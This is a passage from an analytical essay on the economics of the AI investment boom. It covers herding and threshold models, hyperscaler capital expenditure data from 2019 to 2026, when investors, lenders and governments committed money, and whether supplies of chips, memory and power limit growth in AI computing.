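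Losing an early spender is therefore much more dangerous than losing a late one, even if both spend the same amount. When early spenders are also the largest, the direct loss is bigger too. In the three-group example, the group that moved in year 0 accounts for 87% of spending by year 5. If it stopped increasing its budget, growth in total spending would fall from 60% to about 8%, before any other group reacted. If the smallest group stopped spending on AI, total spending would fall by less than 2%.

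Real companies are slower to leave than to join, because they can't easily resell data centres or cancel contracts. Suppose each company stays until the number of others spending falls more than ten below the number it needed to join. Any ten companies could then leave without anyone following them, but an eleventh departure could start a collapse. Commitments that are hard to undo protect a boom against small losses of confidence, but they also make the remaining risk harder to see.

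Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, explain why a reversal could be sudden even when doubts build up slowly. While firms stick to their routines, others can't see what they have learned privately. Eventually the bad news passes a threshold for some firms and they change course, which reveals what they knew, and the rest of the market reacts. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to investment in an industry. In the case of AI, several companies could each have disappointing results and keep building because the others still seem confident. Everyone would then learn from the first large cut that the doubts were widespread. Good news could stay hidden in the same way, so the mechanism could also produce a sudden rise.

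If lenders lost confidence, companies that still believed in AI might have to cut their spending too. How quickly they did so would depend on their reserves. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their spending.

Some investors may also leave because too many others have joined. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, use the term "reverse bandwagon" for people becoming less willing to buy as more others do. A cloud company might start building when half of its rivals are building, since that suggests there is a market, and stop when nearly all of them are, since the market will be too crowded to make a profit. Granovetter points out that when people behave this way, participation may never settle and can swing up and down even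 though nobody's preferences have changed. AI spending could likewise go through several booms and retreats while investors' opinion of the technology stayed the same.

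## Did investors, cloud companies and governments recognise AI at different times?

The pattern of AI spending so far can be checked against several years of accounts. The best records are for the hyperscalers, which publish their capital expenditure every quarter. The evidence for investors and governments is patchier, and their actual spending is a better guide to their beliefs than their announcements.

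### Capital expenditure since 2019

Charles Fitzgerald, who writes the blog Platformonomics, has added up the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure every year for a decade. The table uses his totals for Amazon, Google and Microsoft from *Follow the CAPEX* (2021) and later editions, and Meta's reported figures for 2019 to 2021. For 2026 it uses the midpoint of the companies' latest guidance, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts at $720 billion to $740 billion.

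| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Increase on the year before | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $89 billion | | |
| 2020 | $113 billion | 26% | 23% |
| 2021 | $143 billion | 27% | 24% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 11% | 11% |
| 2023 | $155 billion | −3% | −3% |
| 2024 | $251 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% | 51% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $730 billion | 75% | 56% |

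A single break between 2023 and 2024, with growth averaging 14% before it and 52% after, explains 83% of the variation in the seven continuous growth rates. Steady acceleration, with the growth rate rising by the same amount every year, explains only 43%. Adding a second break in 2022, when growth fell, raises the share explained from 83% to 96%, but that fall had little to do with AI. Amazon had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and was cutting back.

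This is a rough comparison, not a formal test. It uses only seven numbers, the last of which is partly a forecast, and a break looks more convincing when the analyst picks its date after seeing the data.

Epoch AI fits one constant growth rate to quarterly spending by the same four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The rate is 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%, or 54% as a continuous rate. Because Epoch AI chose the starting quarter, the fit can't show when fast growth began, but it is more useful for checking whether later spending followed the same trend. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends the trend to $770 billion in 2026 and notes that companies and analysts expected somewhat less. The latest guidance for the four companies, plus a forecast of $65 billion for Oracle, comes to $795 billion.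 The two totals use slightly different definitions, but there is no sign of a second break in 2026.

Wachter and Wachter also see something unusual in 2024, but growth in their five-company total keeps accelerating, from 51% that year to 69% in 2025 and a forecast 98% in 2026. Much of the last jump seems to come from how they count Microsoft. Their $65 billion for 2025 covers its financial year to June 2025, while their $175 billion for 2026 is an analyst forecast that appears to use a broader definition. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts Microsoft's spending at $118 billion for calendar year 2025, including equipment acquired through finance leases. Replacing the $65 billion with that figure lowers the five-company growth rate for 2026 from 98% to 74%, only a little faster than in the two years before.

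### The case for 2022

Panday and Gruenwald, of the financial data company S&P Global, put the turning point in 2022, citing among other reasons the release of ChatGPT and the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. They estimate that by the second quarter of 2025, investment in data centres and related technology had made US GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger than if such investment had kept growing as it did from 2011 to 2022. Spending on data centre construction was almost four times its 2021 level, while construction of other structures was roughly flat.

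This supports the view that something changed after 2022, but the calculation doesn't test the date, because it treats 2011 to 2022 as the normal period and counts any later acceleration as a departure from it. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, too late to affect that year's budgets. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, also dates the surge in hyperscaler spending from ChatGPT's launch, but four of the largest spenders slightly cut their combined capital expenditure the following year.

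AI chip sales provide better evidence for an early date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since, at about 2.5 times a year. If chip sales surged while hyperscalers' total spending stayed flat, some of these companies were probably buying AI chips instead of other things. They would then have shifted their spending toward AI about a year before they increased the total. The earlier date is more relevant to forecasts of AI computing.

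US national accounts don't give a clear date either. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annualised 36% in the first quarter of 2025, 20% in the second and 5% in the third. It compares the first-quarter growth to the boom that followed the launch of IBM's personal computers in the 1980s. But Panday and Gruenwald point out that companies were importing computers early to avoid tariffs. A break test on these quarterly figures could easily detect the effect of trade policy instead of a change in beliefs about AI.

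### Is growth about to slow?

Quarterly spending by the four companies rose from about $133 billion at the start of 2026 to $172 billion and then to just over $210 billion. Their guidance leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, so quarter-on-quarter growth would almost stop. But guidance has not been a reliable upper limit this year. In January it was a little over $640 billion for 2026, and by July, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), it had passed $735 billion.

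The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, telling investors only that spending will "accelerate" or "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, 37% more than in 2026. The Wachters estimate $1.09 trillion for five companies, 44% more than their 2026 figure. Either would be the slowest growth since 2023, though spending would still rise by hundreds of billions of dollars.

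Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) presents a longer scenario, based on analysts' expectations for Nvidia's sales. Spending on AI chips, data centres and power rises 32%, from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1 trillion in 2027, but by 2030 it is growing at only 13% a year. Lee and Greenbaum present this as a baseline for testing assumptions, not a forecast. Three years of fast growth fit equally well with a lasting switch to faster growth and with a move to a higher level of investment, as under partial adjustment. If spending does level off as in this scenario, the boom will look more like a move to a higher level.

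### Microsoft moved a year before its rivals

The four-company total hides large differences between the companies.

| Change in capital expenditure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10% | 45% | 83% | 56% | 44% |
| Google | 28% | 2% | 63% | 74% | 119% |
| Amazon | −9% | −20% | 56% | 61% | 63% |
| Meta | 67% | −12% | 40% | 84% | 94% |

Microsoft changed course in 2023, when its spending rose by $12.8 billion. The companies' combined spending still fell slightly that year because Amazon cut its spending by $13.8 billion and Meta by about $4 billion. Combined spending has grown fairly steadily since 2024, partly because growth in Microsoft's spending has slowed for two years while growth in Google's and Meta's has sped up.

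Microsoft could see demand for AI in its own operations because its partner OpenAI ran ChatGPT in Microsoft's data centres, whereas Google and Amazon had to infer it from outside. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) estimates, from the rise in Microsoft's capital expenditure relative to its revenue, that AI led the company to invest about $9 billion extra in 2023. The estimate excludes the billions Microsoft paid to rent chips from smaller cloud companies, because accountants treat that rent as a running cost.

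Google reacted more slowly, though it had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, but its capital expenditure rose by only 2% in 2023, less than inflation. More than a third of that year's spending came in the fourth quarter, so spending began to climb near the end of the year. Fitzgerald takes the delay as a sign that expansion is slow even for a company that already owns data centres worldwide.

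Amazon's recognition of AI is the hardest to date. Spending by its cloud division, AWS, fell by 10% in 2023, the first fall on record, while the company was talking constantly about generative AI. AWS then more than doubled its capital expenditure in 2024. Amazon therefore recognised AI in 2023 if judged by its statements, but in 2024 if judged by its budget. The 2023 cut doesn't prove that Amazon's managers doubted AI. The company had a new chief executive who was looking for savings everywhere, AWS had more ordinary capacity than it needed, and a dispute with Nvidia seems to have left it with fewer AI chips to buy than its size would suggest.

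Counting only AWS, rather than all of Amazon, gives a cleaner series because it excludes the warehouses. On this measure, spending by the four companies rose by 6% in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. The break comes at the same point as when all of Amazon is counted, and is slightly sharper.

Oracle increased its spending later still. The Wachters' figures show its capital expenditure falling from $9 billion to $7 billion in the financial year to May 2024, then tripling to $21 billion the following year, with a forecast of $65 billion for 2026. Spending by newer companies has also grown quickly. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialised cloud companies (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, which adds a tenth to the five-company total for 2025.

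The large hyperscalers therefore moved within about a year of one another, and those with a better view of demand moved earlier. A model with a single date in late 2023 would reproduce their combined spending quite well, since Microsoft accounted for only 18% of it in 2022, but it would be worse at explaining why they moved. Google, Amazon and Meta may have followed Microsoft because it was a rival, or all of them may have reacted to ChatGPT at the speeds their circumstances allowed, and their accounts are consistent with either explanation.

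### Investors paid earlier, lenders later

Hyperscalers can also back AI by buying shares in its developers. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, four years before it raised its own capital expenditure. Carpinelli and colleagues put its total investment in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 at more than $13 billion. So even a single company can have two recognition dates, because it can make a smaller, speculative investment in AI years before it commits its own capital budget.

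Some venture investors also put money into AI before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million without having released a product. Most of the money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, so the deal is weak evidence about venture investors as a group. It does show that a developer could raise money before AI was widely recognised.

The stock market reacted abruptly. On 25 May 2023, the day after Nvidia forecast quarterly sales more than 50% above analysts' expectations, its shares rose by 24%. Microsoft had already started to spend, but the other hyperscalers' total spending had not yet turned upward. Shareholders learned about the boom from a supplier's orders months before it was obvious in the customers' accounts. However, buying existing Nvidia shares made it cheaper for Nvidia to raise money, which it hardly needed, and did not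 directly fund data centres.

Bond buyers and other lenders had little reason to take a position until later, because the hyperscalers could pay for almost everything from their profits. S&P Global (2026) calculates that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital expenditure in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. That cushion has since been shrinking. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four largest hyperscalers had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure), down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected in June that cash capital expenditure at the five largest companies would exceed the cash their businesses generated that quarter.

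The companies have therefore turned to outside money. Google sold a 100-year bond, and investors offered ten times what it wanted to borrow. Oracle set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for its next year of construction. Meta owns 20% of its data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing the remaining 80%, or about $33 billion.

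Lenders can greatly speed up AI spending without taking a view on AI's value, so not all of this lending shows that they recognise it. Someone who buys a 100-year bond from Google is betting that Google will survive, and would get the same interest whether AI transformed the economy or only improved web search. Meta has guaranteed investors' returns in the Louisiana project if it doesn't renew the lease, so they are relying largely on Meta's advertising profits.

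Most other companies haven't made a comparable change in investment. According to S&P Global, the five largest hyperscalers accounted for 13% of all capital expenditure in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. The Wachters cite an estimate that US corporate investment in equipment would have shrunk without AI. A car maker can use AI without building data centres, so its low capital expenditure doesn't prove that it doubts AI's importance. But the recorded change in spending comes from a few very rich companies, so it is much narrower than the worldwide wake-up Davidson describes.

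### What Stargate committed

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* describes a plan to invest $100 billion immediately, and the headline figure was $500 billion over four years. The federal government offered political support but no money, although many people assumed that Stargate was a government programme because President Trump presented it at the White House. The initial shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and SoftBank took responsibility for the finances.

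The partners announced that they intended to invest $500 billion, but they had not raised that amount at the time. For comparison, $100 billion would have been almost a quarter of what the four largest hyperscalers spent in all of 2025. Oracle spent $21 billion in its financial year to May 2025, but that included work for all its customers. SoftBank and OpenAI still had to raise most of their contributions from lenders and other investors.

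A forecaster can't add Stargate's headline figure to hyperscaler spending, because some of the money would be counted twice. When Oracle buys chips for an OpenAI data centre, the purchase appears in Oracle's capital expenditure. But the Wachters note that Oracle leaves out equipment that customers pay for in advance or supply themselves, so part of the physical construction doesn't appear there. January 2025 is useful as a recognition date mainly for SoftBank and Abu Dhabi, which put capital behind the plan. OpenAI had already been trying to get more computing power for years.

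### Governments: chips first, then AI

Public money for chip factories came before the AI boom. The US Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, with $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, and Carpinelli and colleagues report that some of the plants it supports have started production. Panday and Gruenwald found that by 2025 American companies were spending more on factories for computers and electronics than on all other factories combined. But cars, phones and weapons also use chips, and the politicians who passed the act were worried mainly about the pandemic's chip shortages and about relying on Taiwan.

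China's case is similar. Its national semiconductor fund dates from 2014, and a third round in May 2024 had capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The timing fits a response to AI, but also to the restrictions on chip exports that the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. Those restrictions targeted chips for training AI, so American officials clearly thought AI was strategically important before ChatGPT came out, but the restrictions cost the US government almost nothing. Davidson described this gap between knowing that AI matters and spending accordingly.

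It is easier to date when the Gulf states recognised AI, because they have invested in it directly. Abu Dhabi founded MGX in March 2024, and Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. That month the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States contributed diplomatically, since the campus depends on American permission to import advanced chips.

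Governments have spent less on AI computing than companies have. In January 2024 the United States started a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to AI computing, some of it donated by technology companies. The European Union announced a larger plan, InvestAI, in February 2025. It aimed to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion to help build large AI computing centres. The European Commission expected private investors to supply most of the total.

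Military purchases of the most advanced AI models were small until at least 2025. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than the four largest hyperscalers spent on an average day that year. Armed forces also buy AI as part of weapons and intelligence systems, where its cost is hard to separate from the rest.

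These sums aren't directly comparable, because a subsidy budget, a fund's capital, a fundraising target and the upper limit of a contract are different kinds of promise, and governments may take years to pay them out, if they do at all. The Gulf states changed their spending because of AI in about 2024, and the European Union did so in 2025. The United States and China were subsidising chips earlier, for reasons that would have existed without AI. In all four places, large public sums aimed specifically at AI came after Microsoft's shift in 2023, so governments seem to have moved late.

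### Pauses, cuts and doubts

Microsoft, the company that moved first, has made the clearest retreat so far. In late 2024 it slowed construction, gave up leases for data centres that would have used gigawatts of power, and told investors that its capital expenditure would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later, and its spending still rose by 56% in 2025.

Fitzgerald finds the episode puzzling. Microsoft was then renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, which wanted to buy computing from other companies too. If OpenAI took its business to Oracle, Microsoft would need fewer data centres even if total demand for AI stayed the same. The pause may therefore have been a judgement about one customer. It barely shows in yearly figures and had no obvious effect on Google, Amazon or Meta, which each raised their spending by more than 60% in 2025. A threshold model with strong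 influence between rivals would have predicted more hesitation from those three companies.

On 27 January 2025, a week after the Stargate announcement, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value because a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that developers could build good AI with far fewer chips. The hyperscalers didn't join investors in pulling back. Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $65 billion for 2025 and spent $72 billion.

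Microsoft's October 2026 results probably reflect a delay in spending rather than another retreat. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, reports that capital expenditure in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, 30% more than a year earlier but well below the $50.7 billion analysts had forecast. Microsoft also lowered its guidance for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. It blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and it expects to spend more than $50 billion in the December quarter, according to 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). Microsoft would be unlikely to raise its spending by a tenth in one quarter if it had lost faith in AI.

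The mix of Microsoft's spending has changed more than the total. About three quarters went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half the year before. This could be a sign of caution about the long run, because chips start earning money sooner than new buildings do, and a company that buys fewer buildings has less to lose if demand disappoints. It could equally mean that Microsoft is filling buildings it has already finished, and one year is too little evidence to tell.

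Google has been less cautious. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and similar obligations. Together these are more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although they also cover energy and goods for resale. Amazon's managers told investors that it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that they would miss the opportunity if they waited.

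Investors disagree more openly than managers do. The results in which Amazon promised to spend more in 2027 disappointed its shareholders. The fund manager Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, disclosed in November 2025 that he had bought options that would pay out if Nvidia's shares fell. In the same month SoftBank revealed that it had sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion, partly to fund its investment in OpenAI. Some saw the sale as a warning from an insider, but SoftBank was moving from one bet on AI to a riskier one. Share sales are therefore a poor measure of doubt about AI unless we know where the money went.

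Construction delays could also make investors doubt demand. Lee and Greenbaum describe how late power connections, permits and equipment lengthen the time between paying for a data centre and opening it. In their base case, this only postpones construction. But if many projects stall at once, investors may stop asking when the data centres will open and start asking whether enough customers will ever pay for them. Companies might then cut their plans even though the technology had not changed. As of April 2026, Lee and Greenbaum thought the industry was closer to the base case, but not by much.

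### What a dollar of capital expenditure buys

All these dates depend on company accounts, which aren't designed for studying AI. The capital expenditure they report also includes offices, delivery vans and ordinary servers. Amazon alone spent about $38 billion outside AWS in 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues note that cloud companies don't report AI separately and that conventional services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. AI spending must have grown faster than total capital expenditure since 2022, because it started as a much smaller share of the total.

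Higher prices have the opposite effect. Lee and Greenbaum report that a conventional cloud data centre cost roughly $10 million per megawatt of capacity, and a new one for AI costs $15 million to $20 million. But buildings are a minority of AI spending. Their scenario for 2026 includes $232 billion for data centres at $15 million per megawatt. At $10 million per megawatt, the same capacity would cost about $155 billion, which would lower total AI spending that year by only 10%. Microsoft is also paying more for memory. Together, these price rises account for some of the nearly fivefold increase in spending over three years, but not most of it.

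The timing of purchases causes smaller errors. At the end of 2025, Amazon had received more than $10 billion of infrastructure it hadn't yet paid for, so the date of a purchase depends on whether the analyst counts deliveries or payments. Companies that rent computing or let outside investors own their data centres also appear to spend less than they do.

The 2024 break became obvious only later. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) reviewed the 2022 accounts and found no answer to how enthusiasm for AI would affect infrastructure spending, and Google was telling investors to expect a flat year. A year later, Fitzgerald could see Microsoft's turn clearly but only a possible "glimmer" of one at Google. An observer in early 2022 might even have reported a break unrelated to AI. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2022) recorded that spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft had just grown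 by 32% and 28% in two successive years, but growth then almost stopped. Forecasters may have to wait a couple of years to know whether a switch has flipped.

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown at a continuous rate of 52% a year since 2023, well above Davidson's figure of 22% for growth in chip production after wake-up. But Davidson's figure counts chips, while capital expenditure also includes buildings and power equipment, and it rises when prices do.

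Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a continuous rate of 92%. Computation per dollar improves at about 40% a year, so spending on chips grows at roughly 52%, the same rate as capital expenditure as a whole. If the price of a typical chip had stayed the same, the number of chips would also have grown at 52%. For the number to have grown at only the 22% Davidson assumed, the price of a typical chip must have risen by about 35% every year. New AI chips do cost more than old ones, but unless prices have risen that steeply, chip makers have been increasing their output faster than he assumed they could even after the whole world had recognised AI.

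## Does the timing of recognition matter when chips are scarce?

Faster growth in spending speeds up AI only if the money buys more chips. Davidson expected chip production to fall far behind demand after wake-up. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of someone trying to spend $100 billion on AI chips when Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $10 billion a year. Once Nvidia's output ran out, the buyer would have to settle for ordinary chips, which are much worse for AI. Spending $100 billion on AI researchers would also fail, because the field is small and needs years to train newcomers.

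He thought higher pay would increase supply somewhat by drawing people away from other lucrative work. But only a few people know enough to train the newcomers, so past a certain point extra money would make little difference.

### How fast can chip production grow?

Davidson's growth rate of 22% a year, which doubles production every 3.2 years, is based on comparisons with TSMC, wartime munitions and the time it takes to build a chip factory. TSMC's capital expenditure was growing at 35% a year but its workforce at 8%, so Davidson doubted that the company could sustain 30% growth in output for long. Wartime governments had converted existing factories to make munitions, which he thought impossible for the most advanced chips. The factory estimate assumes that the staff of every existing plant can help build another while training people to run it, an assumption he called aggressive.

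He gave little weight to the chip industry's total revenue, which had grown at 6% to 18%, because weak demand had held it back. He also set aside the AI chip market, then growing at about 30%, because AI chips were probably taking factory space from other chips.

A growth rate below 10% seemed too slow to him for a world trying its hardest to make more chips, and one above 40% would double output in less than 21 months. None of his comparisons measures how fast chip production grows when buyers will pay almost anything, because that situation had never occurred.

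### The same chips at different prices

Suppose chip makers sell a million AI chips this year at $30,000 each, for a total of $30 billion, and can raise output by at most 22% a year. In one case, buyers' budgets jump to $90 billion next year and stay there. In the other, budgets rise by $15 billion a year and reach $90 billion four years from now.

| Year | Chips made | Price if budgets jump | Price if budgets rise gradually |
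|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 million | $72,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | 1.55 million | $58,000 | $39,000 |
| 3 | 1.93 million | $47,000 | $39,000 |
| 4 | 2.41 million | $37,000 | $37,000 |

Buyers get 7.1 million chips over the four years in both cases. They pay $360 billion after a jump and $270 billion after a gradual rise, and the extra $90 billion is profit for the sellers.

If sellers kept the price at $30,000, the difference would appear in waiting times. After a jump, buyers would order 3 million chips in the first year and receive 1.25 million, and the factories would need more than another year to clear the backlog. After a gradual rise, they would need about two months.

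The result changes little if chip supply responds slightly to price. If manufacturers made 7% more chips when the price doubled, twice the budget would buy 6.5% more chips and ten times the budget only 23% more.

However, scarcity makes timing more important for an individual buyer. If one company adds $15 billion in year 1 while everyone else still spends $30 billion, it gets a third of the chips. If the others have already raised their budgets to $90 billion, it gets a seventh for the same money. An early buyer can therefore train a much larger system even though the world has no more chips.

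### Suppliers have to recognise AI too

The table assumes that chip makers expand as fast as they can from the start, so they must already be convinced of AI's value. Suppose instead that output grows at 6% a year until they are convinced and at 22% afterwards. If they take two years longer to be convinced, output is 27% lower at every later date, however much buyers are willing to pay.

Buyers' recognition then matters because it can persuade suppliers to expand. A price of $72,000 gives suppliers a much stronger reason to build a factory than a price of $36,000, and more money to build it with. A sudden rise in demand could therefore lead to more chips a few years later, even if it added hardly any at first.

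But the companies that own the factories receive only a small part of a higher price. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre chips at roughly 75%. When Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000, about $10,000 goes to TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers for making it. If scarcity pushes the price to $50,000, Nvidia can keep the whole increase. TSMC would still bear most of the loss if it built a factory and the orders stopped.

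TSMC was slow to expand. Its capital expenditure fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to $30.4 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. Its spending turned upward a year after the hyperscalers' did, and in 2025 was only 13% higher than before the AI boom. For 2026 the company initially planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts he was nervous about whether the demand would last, and that investing so much carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

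The totals make TSMC look more cautious about AI than it was. Sales of phones and computers were weak in 2023, so TSMC had less need for other kinds of new factories. But in both 2024 and 2025 it roughly doubled its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory.

Memory makers entered the boom in worse shape. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. When ChatGPT came out, memory prices were collapsing after a glut. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, had just decided to cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung cut production the following spring. The cuts made sense at the time, but new memory factories take years to build, so they limited the industry's supply when AI demand surged.

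General Electric and Siemens had also suffered from building too much, and each cut thousands of jobs in its power business after demand for gas turbines fell short in the 2010s. According to the essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, turbine makers together invest only about $5 billion a year. The essay argues that AI companies could easily increase this investment. Generating equipment is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so a developer could pay double for faster delivery without adding much to the total. Paying double for 100 gigawatts of equipment would add $100 billion, equal to 20 years of the turbine makers' investment.

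This is a good argument that supply responds to money over several years. It is weaker for the next year or two, because higher prices don't quickly produce more welders or electricians, and the essay itself suggests that labour may become the worst shortage.

Many requests for power are speculative, which gives electric utilities another reason to wait. Developers ask for connections in several places and build in one. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator allowed the utility AEP Ohio to bill new data centres for at least 85% of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A utility that had built for 30 gigawatts would have left its other customers paying for unneeded power lines.

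Large buyers can overcome this caution by taking on the risk themselves. The investor Tunguz counts $581 billion in Nvidia's supply commitments, power guarantees, leases and shareholdings in its customers. A supplier with a guaranteed order only needs to believe that Nvidia will pay, even if it doubts AI. One company's recognition of AI can therefore substitute for that of many others, but more of the losses will fall on that company if it is wrong.

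### Was 22% too low?

Nvidia's sales have grown far faster than Davidson's rate for chip production. Neuron Makers' *The Hinge of the Global Economy* reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion to more than $115 billion in two fiscal years. In the quarter to April 2026 alone, it was about $75 billion, according to the newsletter *NVIDIA, Decoded*. At that rate, Davidson's buyer with $100 billion would be asking for chips worth four months of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

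Higher prices could account for much of this growth. Annualised, that quarter's revenue is 30 times the $10 billion in Davidson's example, from about four and a half years earlier. He assumed that the price of a leading chip would stay near $10,000 in the long run. Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, including its share of the server around it. If the price really had risen eightfold, Nvidia would be selling only about four times as many chips. That is growth of roughly 30% a year, which is within Davidson's range.

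That comparison overstates the price rise. His $10,000 excludes the server, and most of the chips Nvidia sold that quarter were older and cheaper than Rubin. Nvidia's recent chips also combine two large pieces of silicon, while its 2021 chips had one. If the price of a typical chip rose fourfold and the silicon in it doubled, the output of AI silicon grew 15-fold, or about 60% a year. The data are too rough to settle which estimate is right, but the second seems closer.

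Yet TSMC, which makes nearly all of these chips, grew much more slowly. Its total revenue rose from $75.9 billion in 2022 to $122.4 billion in 2025, a continuously compounded rate of 16% a year. AI chips could grow faster because they took up a larger share of its factory capacity. Davidson had set aside the AI chip market because of this displacement. So he may have been about right on how fast the industry can expand and still have badly underestimated the growth of AI chips. The Full Takeoff Model doesn't distinguish computing power used for AI from the rest, which he acknowledged as a weakness.

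AI chips can't displace other chips for ever. TSMC put AI processors at just under a fifth of its 2025 revenue, so their share could rise at most about fivefold. If AI chip output keeps growing at 60% a year while total output grows at 22%, AI chips will fill every factory in a little over four years. After that, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the industry's total output.

In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) reports that the company projects 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year and says demand is growing at 100%. If Nvidia could meet all demand this year, growth at these rates would leave about 15% of demand unmet next year. This is what Davidson's argument predicts, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in describing its products as scarce.

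Nvidia's accounts give some reason to doubt that chips are scarce. Tunguz calculates that customers now take 60 days to pay, up from 45, and that they owe Nvidia $63 billion. A seller that can't meet demand shouldn't need to offer easier credit. Nvidia may offer it to avoid depending on a few hyperscalers, but some of the demand it reports may exist only because it helps finance the buyers.

There are clearer signs of scarcity elsewhere. An earlier Microsoft plan to spend about $190 billion in 2026 included about $25 billion, or 13%, for higher component prices rather than extra equipment, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Macro Framework*, an online guide to the industry. Old chips have also kept their value. Lee and Greenbaum note that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips are high enough to suggest useful lives of at least five or six years, possibly because AI companies are short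 of capacity.

Keeping old chips longer gets only a little more computing from the same factories. If production grows at 22% a year, keeping chips for six years instead of four puts 25% more of them in use. But newer chips are so much more powerful that, at the recent growth rate of computing power sold, this adds only about 2% to total computing power.

### From chips to power lines

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) named slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on data-centre growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, treats the grid as a tighter constraint than chips and mentions 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

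The IEA's forecasts are some of the best evidence for Davidson's view. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows that capital expenditure by five technology companies has overtaken world investment in oil and gas production. Yet bottlenecks have kept the agency's central outlook for data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it published in 2025. Data centres' demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, while the four largest hyperscalers increased their capital expenditure by 66%.

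Some of that gap would exist without any shortage. Electricity demand depends on all the data centres already running, while capital expenditure pays for future ones, and newer chips do more computation per unit of power. A two-year delay between paying for a data centre and opening it would look much like a limit on supply.

The IEA expects bottlenecks to cause a delay more than a permanent limit. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it judges that they make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could lead to higher demand after 2030. If so, how early turbine and memory makers recognise AI in the 2020s will affect how much computing the world has in the 2030s.

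Developers are already looking for ways to bypass the grid. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. On-site gas plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. This moves some of the demand from utilities to turbine makers, who also have long waiting lists.

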